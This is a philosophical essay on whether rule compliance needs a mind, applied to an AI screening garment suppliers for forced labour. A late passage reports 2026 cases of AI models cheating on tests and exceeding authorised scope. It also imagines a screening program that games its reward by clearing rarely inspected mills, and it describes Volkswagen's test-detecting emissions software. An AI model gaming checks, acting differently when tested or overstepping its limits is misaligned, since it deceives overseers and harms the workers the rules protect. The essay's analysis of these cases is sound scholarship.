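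A more promising answer is that she means plus because she is disposed to give the sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several difficulties with this. Some numbers are so large that she would die before she could take them in, so she has no disposition to give their sum, even though they have one. People can also be disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28, and if he means whatever he is disposed to say, that answer is correct. Finally, her dispositions describe how she would answer, whereas the meaning of "plus" is supposed to determine how she ought to answer.

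Kripke also asked whether it would help to treat the person adding as a machine that embodies addition. A real machine has a limited capacity too, and its parts can bend or melt. To tell a malfunction from a correct result, we need to know which function the designer meant the machine to compute, and the sceptic can then raise the same doubt about what the designer meant.

The same problem arises for compliance. Suppose a program has screened 300 mills and correctly rejected the 20 that use forced labour, all of which are outside Europe. Its record fits the rule "reject mills that use forced labour", but it also fits "reject mills that use forced labour unless they are in Europe". Unlike quus, this alternative is plausible, because a system that learned from those 300 cases might clear a Portuguese mill that uses forced labour. The company can test for this with made-up cases of such mills,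 but Kripke's sceptic would correctly say that any finite set of tests leaves other alternatives open.

But if Kripke's argument shows that the program follows no rule, it shows the same about a human inspector. The philosopher Paul Boghossian, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observed that the argument applies to anything with content, mental or not. The inspector intends to reject mills that use forced labour, and the sceptic can ask what makes that the content of her intention.

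### The communal answer

Answering on Wittgenstein's behalf, Kripke gives up the search for a fact that rules out quus and asks instead when people are entitled to say that someone means plus. They are entitled to if his answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in simple cases, and if his mistakes are recognisable slips rather than bizarre answers like 5. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives the parallel case of "green", where a speaker counts as meaning the usual thing if she uses the word as others do. This way of talking is useful because a customer who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts as she does.

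The test can be applied without looking inside anyone's head. If a screening program agreed with experienced inspectors in enough cases and made only the kinds of mistakes they make, it would be hard to say from the test alone that the program was following a different rule.

The main objection is that the community's test is itself a rule. People who apply it are supposed to say that Jones means plus when his answers agree with theirs. But a sceptic can ask what makes it true that they follow this rule, rather than one that treats disagreement as agreement from next year onwards. The whole community's agreement doesn't help, because all its members together have worked out only finitely many sums. Wright (1984) noted that Kripke's reading needs the community to be in a better position than someone trying to follow a rule alone. It is hard to see why it would be if the original argument is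 sound.

This objection seems right if the communal answer is meant to explain what following a rule is. It is a weaker objection to using the test in practice. A company can compare a new inspector's verdicts with her colleagues' and treat a bizarre mistake as a sign that she has learned the wrong rule, even if no philosopher has answered the sceptic.

### Sellars on behaviour that fits a pattern because of the pattern

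The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars had already looked for something between conforming to a rule and obeying it. His 1954 paper "Some Reflections on Language Games" begins with a puzzle about the idea that learning a language means learning to obey its rules. To obey a rule, in Sellars's sense, one has to have it in mind and intend to do what it requires. But a rule is stated in words, so the learner would already need a language to understand it, and another language to learn that one, and so on, which means nobody could ever start.

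A child who makes the right noises by accident is not speaking, so the puzzle cannot be solved by saying that a child only has to conform to the rules. Sellars therefore introduced the concept of pattern-governed behaviour, which occurs because of a pattern even though the agent does not have the pattern in mind.

Sellars's example is the dance of a bee that has returned from a field of clover. Each turn and wiggle occurs because it belongs to the dance as a whole, but the bee does not intend to perform a dance. Bees that danced in this pattern led others to food, so the tendency spread. Training plays the same role for a child that natural selection played for the bees. Parents, with the rules of the language in mind, encourage some responses and discourage others. Auerbach, in *Sellars on Following a Rule*, quotes a later definition by Sellars that makes selective reinforcement central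 to the idea. Auerbach takes Sellars's main point to be that following a rule does not require intentionality. Sellars's 1954 terms warrant a more cautious reading, because he kept the word "obeying" for agents that have the rule in mind.

Habitual, semi-automatic compliance in humans fits only partly into this middle category. The driver who brakes without thinking may do so because of her training, but she can also state the rule and notice when she has broken it. Sellars would say that she can obey the rule as well as act out the pattern. Participants in Gächter and colleagues' experiments fit even less well, because the experimenters gave them the rule at the start. They may have stopped thinking about it later, but their compliance began with understanding an instruction.

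Some machines can comply with a rule in a fuller sense than the rusty barrier, which merely conforms to one. If developers reward a chatbot for refusing to help with fraud and discourage it from helping, it will refuse such requests because its developers wanted that pattern. It doesn't need to deliberate or have the rule in mind. Such cases are probably the best philosophical support for the idea that compliance can be semi-automatic and mindless.

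There are two reasons to be careful with the chatbot example. First, the developers had the rule in mind even if the chatbot did not, so the example shows that the complying agent may not need a mind, not that the whole arrangement can do without one. In a later paper, Sellars remarked that clock chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour. The clock has no duties, and if the chimes are late, somebody else has to fix them. Second, training consists of a finite number of rewards. If the developers rewarded refusals only when the request contained the word "fraud", the chatbot may have learned to refuse requests containing that word.

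### Can a machine do more than behave as if it followed rules?

John Searle thought that a machine could not follow a rule merely by running a program. In *The Explanation of Cognition* (1997), he distinguished behaviour that a rule guides from behaviour that a rule only describes. A falling stone covers a distance of ½gt² in time t, but it doesn't calculate this, and the equation doesn't help make it fall. When Searle drives in England, the rule "drive on the left" helps cause him to keep left.

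He argued that it matters which rule causes the behaviour. In a British car, "drive on the left" and "keep the steering wheel nearest the centre line" produce the same driving on a two-lane road, but a driver could be following only one of them. Putting her in a French car would help to show which, because the steering wheel is on the other side, and anyone following the rule about the wheel would drive into oncoming traffic.

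Searle lists further marks of following a rule. The rule sets a standard of success and failure for the person following it. She is conscious of the rule or could become so, and it uses concepts she has. She can choose to break it, and she can adapt it to circumstances, for example by driving around a parked car. The rule also operates in real time. These conditions do not require constant deliberation, and Searle says that a driver still follows the rule after she stops thinking about it. He therefore accepts semi-automatic compliance in people, but he gives no support for inferring from this that compliance is possible without a mind.

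In the 1997 paper, Searle criticized explanations of the mind that appeal to unconscious rules. His dog Ludwig catches tennis balls that bounce off walls, and some cognitive scientists would say that Ludwig unconsciously follows a rule about angles and velocities. Searle replied that such explanations clearly have only two of his marks of rule-following: the rule plays a causal role, and it takes a specific form. Ludwig could never become aware of the mathematics. Searle doubted that even those two features could be present without the rest.

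Searle had applied a similar view to computers in his Reith lectures of 1984. He argued that people follow a rule because of what it means, while computers go through formal procedures and only behave as if they were following rules. The reasoning goes back to *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), where he imagined himself in a room answering questions in Chinese by matching symbols according to instructions in English. His answers look fluent, but he understands no Chinese. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he summarized the argument: programs are purely formal and minds have mental content, so a program alone cannot constitute a mind. On this view, a screening program handles strings of symbols that its users take to be about forced labour, but the program itself has no rule about forced labour.

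Functionalists disagree. They hold that a state is a belief or an intention because of the role it plays, which includes what causes it, how it interacts with other states and what it causes. Rapaport (1988), in *To Think or Not to Think*, a review of Searle's published lectures, compares the mind to a part in a play. Hamlet is an abstract character, Olivier is an actor, and Olivier playing Hamlet is one performance of the part. Rapaport argues that many different media, including computers, could likewise implement mental phenomena. Searle needs to explain why only a brain, or something with a brain's causal powers, could play the part.

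For compliance, this suggests testing how a stored rule works in the system. One test is whether the verdicts change accordingly when the company widens its ban to include a new form of debt bondage. Another is whether the system corrects an earlier verdict when someone points out that it conflicts with the rule. A third uses cases like the French car, where the intended rule and a likely substitute lead to different verdicts. A system that passed many such tests would be guided by the rule in a sense that a stone never is.

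Searle would say that the system still only behaved as if it were following the rule, since it might not be conscious of anything. That may be true, but it seems to matter little to a company that wants to find forced labour. The company needs verdicts that depend on the rule in the right way, which is what the functional tests check. Searle also requires that a rule-follower be able to choose to break the rule, which is an odd condition to insist on here because that ability is one of the things that makes companies nervous about human inspectors.

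### Rules that mention the agent's own mind

The argument so far leaves out what moral rules are about. "Do not buy from this supplier" concerns an outward act. Whether a purchasing program keeps this rule depends on whether it places an order, not on whether it has a mind.

"Do not lie" is different because, on the usual definition, lying means saying something one believes to be false in order to deceive someone. If a program has no beliefs or aims, it cannot lie, and neither can a doorbell. Both trivially satisfy this rule and the rule "do not intend harm", because they lack the mental states needed to break them. By contrast, "act in good faith" is a positive duty that, on its ordinary meaning, requires honest beliefs and sincere intentions, so a doorbell cannot fulfil it even though it never acts in bad faith.

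Trivial success does little to protect anyone who deals with the program. If it sends a mill false information about future orders, the mill may hire staff it cannot pay, just as it might if a buyer had lied.

A company could try to rewrite these rules in terms of outward behaviour. Instead of "do not lie", it might tell the program not to state anything that its records contradict. But that would permit the statement "no inspector has ever found forced labour at this mill" about a mill that no inspector has visited. "Do not intend harm" is even harder to rewrite. "Do not cause harm" would prevent the company from dropping almost any supplier, because some workers would lose their jobs. Many moral philosophers distinguish between intending harm and only foreseeing it, but the same outward act may fit either. A company that ends a contract to stop forced labour could send the same letter as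 a company that ends it to punish workers for complaining.

Rules like these are common. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* notes that moral evaluation mainly concerns intentional actions, although people can also deserve blame for something unintended, such as a death a drunk driver causes by accident.

They are a problem mainly for keeping rules, and less so for enforcing them. A program can detect a lie without being able to lie. It might find that a mill's manager reported a 48-hour week to the company on the same day that she wrote to a colleague about shifts of 70 hours. It needs evidence about her beliefs, which it can have without having beliefs of its own. So the garment company's inspection work is less affected than a chatbot that answers suppliers' questions for the company.

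### Functional counterparts of belief and intention

A defender of mindless compliance might reply that an agent does not need real beliefs and intentions to keep such rules, only states that function the same way. Suppose a purchasing program forecasts that orders will fall by a third, but sends a mill's owner a message that they will rise, because mill owners who expect growth offer lower prices. The forecast functions much like a belief, and the program sends the message because of the false belief the message will produce in the owner, which is very close to lying. A rule against this would no longer be trivial, because the program could break it or keep it, either by reporting the forecast or by sending no message about future orders.

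Not every program has states of this kind. If the forecast changed whenever someone worded the question differently, the program would have no settled view for the message to contradict. People have to test a system to find out whether it has a functional counterpart of belief.

Searle would call these "beliefs" only as-if beliefs. For the rule against lying, this does not seem to matter much, since the mill's owner has the same reason to object whether or not the program was conscious of deceiving him. The company could simply forbid functional lying. Good faith is also partly a matter of conduct. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that American states have adopted for commercial dealings, defines it as honesty in fact together with reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing. A program could meet the part about fair dealing through its conduct alone, and functional honesty might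 be enough for the rest. (Whether acting from the right motive also earns moral credit is a further question.)

The reply is much weaker for duties that involve feeling. If a company owes its workers a sincere apology, the workers may want someone to be sorry, and an internal state that produces apologetic letters at the right moments doesn't give them that. Such duties seem to require experience as well as agency.

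Even where functional counterparts are enough, a defender who relies on them must either grant that the program has a mind of some sort or accept a different rule from the original. Functionalists hold that a state that does everything a belief does is a belief, so on their view a program that can really keep the rule against lying has a mind. A defender who rejects functionalism can call the program mindless, but then it keeps that rule only in the way a doorbell does, and the ban on functional lying is a substitute for it. Either way, the defender can still claim that compliance needs no humanlike mind, at least for rules that do not require feeling, but can safely claim that it needs no mind at all only for rules about outward acts.

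## What keeps an agent to a rule

An agent can recognise that a rule applies, understand what it requires, and break it anyway. A purchasing manager who knows that a mill uses forced labour may still buy its cloth. If she doesn't, it is usually because of a motive such as respect for the rule, concern for the workers or fear of getting caught. If compliance happens semi-automatically, these motives may matter less than they seem to, and an agent without them might comply just as well.

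Nyilasy and colleagues cite *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) as evidence for this idea. The paper reports experiments with about 14,000 people, most of whom took part online from the United States between 2014 and 2018.

### Waiting at a red light on a screen

In the basic experiment, participants moved a circle across a screen to a red traffic light and then on to a finish line. They began with 20 money units, worth a dollar in total, and lost one unit every second. The light turned green after 12 seconds. The instructions said that participants would earn most by finishing as fast as possible, but that the rule was to wait for the green light. Participants acted alone and anonymously, nobody punished them for going through the red light, and doing so hurt nobody. According to the supplement to *Why people follow rules*, people who waited typically earned a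 bonus of 35 cents and those who didn't earned 85 cents, so obeying cost about half a dollar.

Between 55% and 70% of participants obeyed the rule, depending on the version of the experiment. Gächter and colleagues also tried a version without a traffic light, in which the rule was to wait in a grey area until a cross disappeared. About 60% obeyed that rule, so habits learned at real traffic lights cannot fully explain why people obeyed.

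Some participants first had to answer two questions about what they would earn by obeying and by disobeying. Of these, 57.3% obeyed, compared with 70.0% of those who answered no questions. Gächter and colleagues suggest that "for many people the default reaction is to follow the rule", and that some people abandon this default when the cost becomes obvious. This is the paper's best support for the idea that compliance is semi-automatic.

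Misunderstandings could also explain the difference between 70.0% and 57.3%. The questions cleared these up, so some of the people who did not get them may have waited only because they hadn't realised that going early paid more. Most people still obeyed after working out what it would cost them, so a failure to think about the money cannot explain why they waited.

### Four motives for obeying

Gächter and colleagues explain rule-following by four motives. A person may respect the rule and follow it because it is the rule. She may respond to incentives, such as a fine. She may want to meet social expectations, which are her beliefs about what other people do and approve of. She may also have social preferences, meaning that she cares about what happens to others. In the basic experiment, only respect for the rule and social expectations could give her a reason to wait, because going earned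 her more money and nobody else stood to gain or lose.

To separate respect from expectations, Gächter and colleagues asked other participants to choose between obeying and disobeying in five situations, which ranged from at most 20% of other people obeying the rule to more than 80%. A different group made the same choice, but their situations varied in how many people disapproved of breaking the rule. About 23% of participants obeyed in all five situations, whatever others did or thought. About 30% obeyed only if enough other people obeyed or disapproved of disobedience. Overall, the share obeying rose from 36% when hardly anyone else obeyed to 60% when nearly everyone did.

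Further experiments added the remaining motives one at a time. The middle column below is calculated from the typical bonuses. For example, a participant who breaks the rule and has a 10% chance of losing her 85 cents can expect 0.9 × 85, or about 77 cents. Obeying earned 35 cents in every version.

| Consequence of breaking the rule | Expected bonus from breaking it | Share who obeyed |
|---|---|---|
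| None | 85 cents | 55% |
| The Red Cross loses a $1 donation | 85 cents | 61% |
| The same, plus a 10% chance of losing the whole bonus | about 77 cents | 62% |
| The same, plus a 90% chance of losing the whole bonus | about 9 cents | 78% |

With these payments, obeying is more profitable only if the chance of punishment is above about 59%. A 10% chance leaves disobedience more than twice as profitable as obedience, and it hardly changed what people did. A 90% chance raised obedience to 78%. Over a fifth of participants therefore disobeyed even though it would probably cost them money. Over half had obeyed when obeying cost them money. Incentives clearly matter, but most of the people who obeyed under a 90% chance of punishment would probably have obeyed without it.

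### Four senses of "automatic"

Psychologists call behaviour automatic for several reasons. In *The four horsemen of automaticity*, Bargh (1994) distinguished four features of automatic processes: lack of awareness, lack of intention, efficiency (the process needs little attention) and lack of control (the person cannot stop it). He pointed out that complex social behaviour usually combines automatic and non-automatic features. A practised typist, for instance, intends to type and can stop, but pays little attention to her fingers. In a review titled *Automaticity*, Moors (2016) also rejected the idea that the features always occur together, and advised anyone who calls a process automatic to specify which features they mean.

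Waiting at the red light on the screen does not look automatic in most of these respects. Participants were aware of the rule because they had just read it. Moors counts a process as intentional if the goal of engaging in it causes it, so someone who waits because she means to obey is waiting intentionally, however little she thought before forming that goal. She could also have stopped obeying at any moment during the 12 seconds in which she watched her money decrease. Many people could evidently adjust their behaviour, since obedience rose when punishment was strong and fell when they saw someone else go through the light.

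That leaves efficiency, where the idea of a default reaction fits best. People may obey with little thought and have to think harder to disobey. One could test this by checking whether participants obey as often while memorising a string of digits, which would leave them less attention for the task. Gächter and colleagues did not run such a test, but they found that patient people were more likely to obey, and they connect this with the self-control that waiting requires. So obeying probably took effort for at least some participants. People prone to shame also obeyed more often. If shame helped keep them at the light, their obedience depended on a capacity to feel.

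Another problem with treating obedience in this task as a default is that anyone who sits still for 12 seconds is obeying. A later study by some of the same researchers, *Group identity and peer effects in rule-following* (Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues, 2025), removes this problem. In it, 7,033 people moved a circle along a Y-shaped path. One branch paid a dollar and the other 50 cents, and the rule was to take the branch that paid less. Neither choice involved waiting. Compliance was still high overall, although it fell when participants saw one of seven other people break the rule. It made no difference whether the rule-breaker belonged to the participant's own group. So people do seem to have a tendency to obey arbitrary rules, not just to sit still.

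It is unclear how stable that tendency is. When the same team repeated the waiting tasks in 2021, only 25% of participants obeyed. The supplement to *Why people follow rules* gives good reasons to distrust this result, since 60% of the participants had suspicious internet addresses and 40% said they had done a similar task before. But only 15% of those who had done one before obeyed, compared with 32% of the others. Perhaps people stop obeying a pointless rule once they have learned what they lose by obeying it, or those who repeat paid studies differ from other people in some other way.

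### From human habit to compliance without a mind

Even if human compliance often takes little attention, the study is weak evidence of compliance "without assuming a mind", which is what Nyilasy and colleagues cite it for. Gächter and colleagues explain much of the compliance by people's ability to think about other minds. Their model assumes that people "weigh up" all four motives when they decide whether to obey. They also argue that people rely on mind-reading, the ability to work out what others think, even when they are alone. When onlookers judged the traffic-light task, 90% thought that most people would find it inappropriate to break the rule, so a pointless rule about a circle had produced beliefs about what others would think within a few minutes.

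The rule was not a moral one either, since waiting for the light protected nobody except in the versions with a donation. Gächter and colleagues expect respect for rules to matter more in everyday life, where rules have a meaning and may evoke guilt or a sense of obligation. If so, a person's mind may contribute more when she keeps a moral rule than when she waits for a light on a screen. All the participants were human, so the study did not compare them with other kinds of agent.

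A defender can reply by pointing to the 23% who obeyed whatever other people did or thought. Their obedience did not depend on consulting anyone's expectations, so a machine that could not form beliefs about other people's opinions might have the same disposition. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that compliance always requires mind-reading, one of the more demanding mental abilities a complying agent might be thought to need.

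People who obey a rule unconditionally may still think about it. The experimenters identified such people by having participants read five descriptions, with the exact payments, and make a choice in each case. Someone who chooses to obey all five times may be acting on a principle she has thought about carefully. A businesswoman who refuses to pay bribes in a country where everyone else pays them also obeys unconditionally, and her refusal may be very deliberate.

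### Lowered voices in the library

Better evidence of automatic compliance comes from an older experiment on the familiar rule of being quiet in libraries. In *The Silence of the Library*, Aarts and Dijksterhuis (2003) showed 69 students a picture of either a library or an empty railway platform. The students then read ten words aloud into a microphone, supposedly to help design communication systems. Those who saw the library and expected to visit it afterwards spoke more quietly, averaging 83.2 decibels, compared with 84.6 for those who saw the library but did not expect to visit and 84.5 for those who saw the platform.

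When questioned afterwards, the students did not suspect that the picture might have affected how they spoke. So the quieter speech seems to have been automatic in two of Bargh's respects, awareness and intention. In another experiment, with 50 students, the same combination of picture and planned visit made people quicker to recognise words such as "quiet" and "whisper". Aarts and Dijksterhuis concluded that a place can call up the behaviour people associate with it without their deciding to behave that way.

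The picture of the library had no effect on students who did not expect to go there, so the automatic behaviour depended on a plan, which is a mental state. This result fits the word "semi-automatic" better than anything in the traffic-light experiments, but it is not an example of compliance without a mind. The experiment also involved no temptation, since the students had nothing to gain by speaking loudly, unlike a manager who can save money by ignoring forced labour.

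The finding may also be fragile. Each group contained only about two dozen students, and the groups differed by less than 1.5 decibels, which a listener would hardly notice. A follow-up, *Automatic Normative Behavior in Environments* (Aarts, Dijksterhuis and Custers, 2003), examined whether the effect depends on a person's tendency to conform, but it came from the same research group, and no one else seems to have repeated the original experiment. Another effect Dijksterhuis had reported, in which thinking about professors improved people's scores on general knowledge questions, failed to appear when many laboratories tested it together in 2018.

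### Changing compliance with an electric current

Researchers can use brain stimulation to study compliance when people must give something up to obey. They pass a weak current through the scalp to make the neurons in one region more or less active, then see whether people's choices change. In *Changing Social Norm Compliance with Noninvasive Brain Stimulation*, Ruff, Ugazio and Fehr (2013) targeted the right lateral prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead. The current changed voluntary compliance and compliance under threat of punishment in opposite directions. According to the abstract, quoted in MindBlog's *Our sense of fairness changes with weak electric stimulation* (2013), it did not change people's beliefs about what the norm required or what punishment to expect.

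If this is right, two people can agree exactly about what a norm requires and what will happen if they break it, and still differ in how far they comply, because knowing a rule does not guarantee the motivation to follow it. The same may well be true of machines, so a company should not assume that a program will follow a rule just because it can state the rule correctly.

Later studies support this only in part. *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation Altered Voluntary Cooperative Norms Compliance* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2018) also reports that stimulation changed voluntary compliance. But *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation of the Right Lateral Prefrontal Cortex* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2018) reports that stimulation did change people's beliefs about the norm in a game about contributing to a common good. Neither study exactly repeated the 2013 experiment.

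*Manipulation of Pro-Sociality and Rule-Following with Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* (Gross, Emmerling and colleagues, 2018) used an arbitrary rule like the one about the traffic light. The researchers asked 103 people to drag balls into a blue or an orange box, and the rule named one of the colours. Obeying sometimes earned money for the participant or a stranger and sometimes cost one of them money. Thirty-six people obeyed every time, and the type of stimulation did not clearly affect how many did so. The others obeyed 98% of the time when the rule was profitable and 44% of the time when it was costly. They obeyed costly rules 52% of the time under a current meant to make the region less active, compared with 32% under a current meant to make it more active.

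Gross and colleagues conclude that the region helps people weigh a rule's drawbacks against their own goals, and that when it works less well, people follow the rule more blindly, even if that means losing money or taking it from a stranger. This would support the idea of semi-automatic compliance, because it suggests that obedience can survive, and even increase, when people do less of this weighing. But neither group that received a real current differed clearly from the group that received a fake one, so the experiment leaves open whether one current increased obedience, the other reduced it, or each had a small effect.

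Evidence about fairness points the other way. In *Neural signatures of different behavioral types in fairness norm compliance*, Gianotti, Nash and colleagues (2018) recorded people's brain activity at rest and compared it with how they behaved in economic games. Some people were fair without any threat of punishment, some were fair only to avoid punishment, and some were unfair throughout. The first group had more activity in the right temporo-parietal junction, a region behind the ear that helps people understand one another. Gianotti and colleagues take this as a sign that they are better at social thinking. Activity at rest is very indirect evidence of what people think about when they choose. But fairness norms protect other people, as a ban on forced labour does, so this result may be more relevant to moral compliance than an experiment with balls and boxes.

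### Temptation without human wants

People find it hard to keep a rule when breaking it would get them something they want. Nyilasy and colleagues think AI avoids this difficulty because it is not alive and so would not enjoy the benefits of cheating.

Simple software needs none of the four motives, because nothing tempts it to break the rule. A program of a few lines could wait at the red light every time, and no bonus would change that. But changing one of those lines would make it go through every red light just as reliably.

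But developers train many AI systems to score well on some measure, and following a rule can lower a system's score much as it can lose a person a bonus. Suppose the garment company rewards a screening program for every supplier it clears and penalises it whenever an inspector later finds forced labour at one of them. The program could score well by examining the evidence carefully or by clearing mills that inspectors seldom visit. If the second method earns more reward, training will push the program towards it, even though the program has no use for money and may not want anything in the ordinary sense.

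In the traffic-light experiment, punishment made obedience worthwhile only if it was likely enough. Likewise, a penalty for clearing a guilty mill has little effect on the program if inspectors discover only one such mill in ten. A much larger penalty might help, but it would also encourage the program to reject honest mills. Because the penalty depends on discovery, it trains the program to avoid the mistakes that inspectors find, which may not be the ones that matter most.

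Reports from 2026 suggest the danger is real. In June, METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, reported that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on tests. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Neither model stood to gain wealth, status or power from this behaviour.

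The reports count against the inference from "this system has no human wants" to "nothing will lead this system to break a rule". The experiments in which language models applied legal rules more consistently than judges did do not rebut this evidence, because they did not make the wrong verdict more rewarding than the right one. The reports do not show that the models had non-human desires, however. A system may exceed its authority because it misreads an instruction, or because its training rewarded finishing the job more than respecting limits. Both models are also general-purpose systems that people were testing, so we cannot infer from the reports how often a program that screens suppliers would do something similar.

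A company could try to build a system that, like the people who obeyed in all five situations, treats a rule as a fixed limit and not as one consideration among several. This is easy for some outward acts. Ordinary software can block every order to a supplier on a banned list, however much another program would gain by placing one. It is much harder when applying the rule takes judgment. A program that is barred from buying from mills that use forced labour can still place an order if it classifies the mill as free of forced labour. People do something similar when they persuade themselves that an arrangement they profit from isn't really forced labour. In both cases, the agent follows the rule according to its own classification of the facts, but temptation has already affected that classification.

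### The owner's motives

A machine with no motives of its own may still serve someone else's. Nyilasy and colleagues use the Volkswagen emissions scandal to illustrate human greed and peer pressure. People at the company did decide to cheat, but software in the cars did much of the cheating. It detected when a car was undergoing an official test and reduced emissions to legal levels for the test. The software felt neither greed nor peer pressure, yet it carried out the deception in millions of cars. Human mechanics could hardly have done the same without one of them revealing it.

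Something similar could happen at the garment company with much less effort. If the directors' bonuses depend on cheap cloth, they can choose the screening program's stricter cutoff, which lets more guilty suppliers escape. They could also leave subcontractors out of the data, or overrule the program when it flags a favourite mill. The program would have no conflict of interest and would still treat every case it received in the same way, but its results would favour the directors.

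Replacing a human inspector with a program moves the conflict of interest but does not necessarily remove it. A company can reduce a human inspector's conflict by making sure that her pay does not depend on what the company buys. If it uses a program, it has to check the same thing for everyone who chooses, adjusts or can overrule the software. The firm that sells the software may also have a conflict, since a client who receives few awkward warnings may be more likely to renew the contract. This does not settle whether the public notices these conflicts when it credits AI with having no ulterior motives.

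One clear advantage of the program is that its settings can leave a record. If a director changes the cutoff the day before a large order, a log can show who did it and when, whereas an inspector who decides to be lenient that day may leave no trace. Nyilasy and colleagues are right to emphasise records that others can check. But a log protects the workers only if it goes to someone outside the directors' control who understands what a change to the settings would do. Testing the program in conditions its owner has not chosen also helps. Researchers discovered the excess emissions of Volkswagen's cars by measuring their exhaust on ordinary roads, where the software did not detect a test.

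## Exceptions, conflicts and instructions that should be refused

An agent can apply a rule correctly, with no temptation to break it, and still do harm because the rule gives the wrong result in that case. In 1993, garment factories in Bangladesh dismissed large numbers of children because they feared an American ban on goods made with child labour. UNICEF later reported that some of the children had moved into more dangerous work, such as breaking stones. The dismissals complied with the rule against child labour, but that rule did not settle whether to dismiss the children at once, when they had nowhere better to go.

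Two rules can also conflict. Suppose the garment company promises anonymity to workers who report abuse, and promises suppliers that they may see the evidence against them. If only one worker could have known about a locked dormitory, showing the supplier the evidence will identify her. Or an instruction may be wrong, as when a director tells an inspector to record every mill as clean before an audit. In all these situations, whoever holds the compliance role has a moral decision to make.

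Nyilasy and colleagues concede part of this. They accept that upholding a rule can take "discretion and context-sensitive judgment", especially when the rule is unclear or conflicts with another norm. They also foresee that an AI looking for modern slavery might notice violations that people miss, act on them, and so begin to reinterpret the norms it was supposed to police. They say it would then be moving from compliance to moral decision-making. Their concession does not cover rules that are clear but wrong.

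### Correcting a rule as its maker would have done

*Of equity*, a chapter in Book V of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, is about laws that fail in particular cases. Aristotle argued that every law is general, but that on some matters no general statement is correct. A legislator therefore writes a law that works in most cases, knowing that it will fail in others. Aristotle blamed neither the law nor the legislator, because the problem comes from the variety of human action. He thought that when a law's general wording fails, people should correct it as the legislator would have if he had been present. He called this correction equity, and compared it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the shape of each stone.

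This account gives a defender of mindless compliance an argument. A person who asks what the legislator would have said is still deferring to somebody else rather than replacing the law with her own morality, even though nobody made the decision she defers to. A program might do the same by predicting what the rule-makers would say. Language models already take a rule's purpose into account in simple cases, and a fairly crude model could predict that people who ban child labour don't want children to end up breaking stones.

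But the directors who adopted the ban may never have thought about what happens to dismissed children, and they might disagree if someone asked them. Then there would be no answer for a program to predict, and somebody would have to decide. Aristotle also had a decent legislator in mind. If the directors adopted the ban only to avoid bad publicity, they might have wanted the factory to dismiss the children quietly, and a program that correctly predicted this and acted on it would make matters worse.

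Aristotle ends the chapter by describing a person who does not insist on his rights when that would harm others, and who accepts less than he is owed even when the law entitles him to more. Simple software tends to do the opposite. For example, it will charge a mill the full penalty for a delivery delayed by a flood because the contract allows it.

### Whether a longer code could contain the exceptions

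A company can write an exception into its rule. For example, the rule might let it keep buying from a mill that employs a child, as long as the mill sends her to school and supports her family in the meantime. If the company could write in every exception, upholding the finished code would take no further moral judgement.

In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), the philosopher John McDowell argued that nobody could write a complete moral code. A kind person reliably does what kindness requires, and because she doesn't do this by luck, McDowell treats her reliability as a form of knowledge, a sensitivity to what each situation demands. He thinks she could not fully state this knowledge as principles from which to deduce the right answer once she had the facts. However carefully she wrote the principles down, she would eventually meet a case in which applying them mechanically struck her as wrong.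 This could happen even if she hadn't changed her mind about kindness, because the principles had never captured all that she knew.

Kant's regress concerns how to tell whether a case falls under a rule. McDowell's problem is that even when a case clearly falls under the rule, the verdict may still be wrong.

McDowell argues that a person's judgements need not be arbitrary just because no principle lies behind them. He uses Wittgenstein's example of a pupil learning to add two. If arithmetic can be rational even though only shared training and reactions keep people adding two in the same way, so can kindness. *Virtue and reason III* (2019), a lecture handout on McDowell's essay, applies this to arguments that end with one person telling another, "You just don't see it." If moral reasoning were always deduction from principles, the two people would merely have failed to work out the answer,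 and the case would not really be hard. A hard case may therefore not be about applying rules correctly.

McDowell's claim that codes fail rests largely on experience, and he does not prove that every possible code must fail. A more modest kind of principle may also survive his argument. Perhaps the fact that an act leaves a child worse off always counts against it, even if other reasons sometimes outweigh that one. A company could list many such reasons, but someone would still have to weigh them against each other to reach a verdict, so the list would not make compliance mechanical.

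Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, used the idea that no code can capture moral judgement as an objection to weapons that choose their own targets. If moral judgement does not reduce to a list of rules, they argued, even a sophisticated robot cannot replicate it. They thought that such judgement needs other abilities, such as moral imagination or the ability to perceive facts as moral considerations, and that robots cannot have these even in principle. (Their other objection, that machines cannot act for the right reasons, concerns moral agency more than exceptions.)

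The step from "no code" to "no machine" was more plausible when programmers wrote out the rules that machines followed. A language model instead learns from examples, somewhat as McDowell's kind person learns from her upbringing. By a code, McDowell meant principles that a person could state and apply. A model's billions of numerical settings don't state what kindness requires, just as a wiring diagram of a kind person's brain wouldn't. A model with perfect judgement therefore wouldn't refute him, although a critic might say that its program is itself a code. His argument counts heavily against upholding morality with a checklist, but much less against systems that learn, unless Purves and colleagues are right about the further abilities, which they need to show separately.

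### Why an enforcer might refuse to make exceptions

Letting people make exceptions to a rule may do more harm than the occasional wrong result of enforcing it strictly. An inspector who can spare a mill for a good reason can also spare it because she likes the owner. Exceptions also tend to go to people who know how to ask for them, and a mill owner with a lawyer will ask more effectively than the workers in his dormitory. Nyilasy and colleagues call the advantage they expect from AI "procedural rather than substantive", because it comes from how evenly AI would enforce the rule.

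MacIntosh (2016) goes much further in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, arguing that the values behind the rule of law require people to automate it. He defends having machines formulate the law as well as administer and enforce it. One can accept part of this argument without handing all of that to machines. If officials can set a law aside whenever they find a reason to, people who depend on it can't be sure what protection they have.

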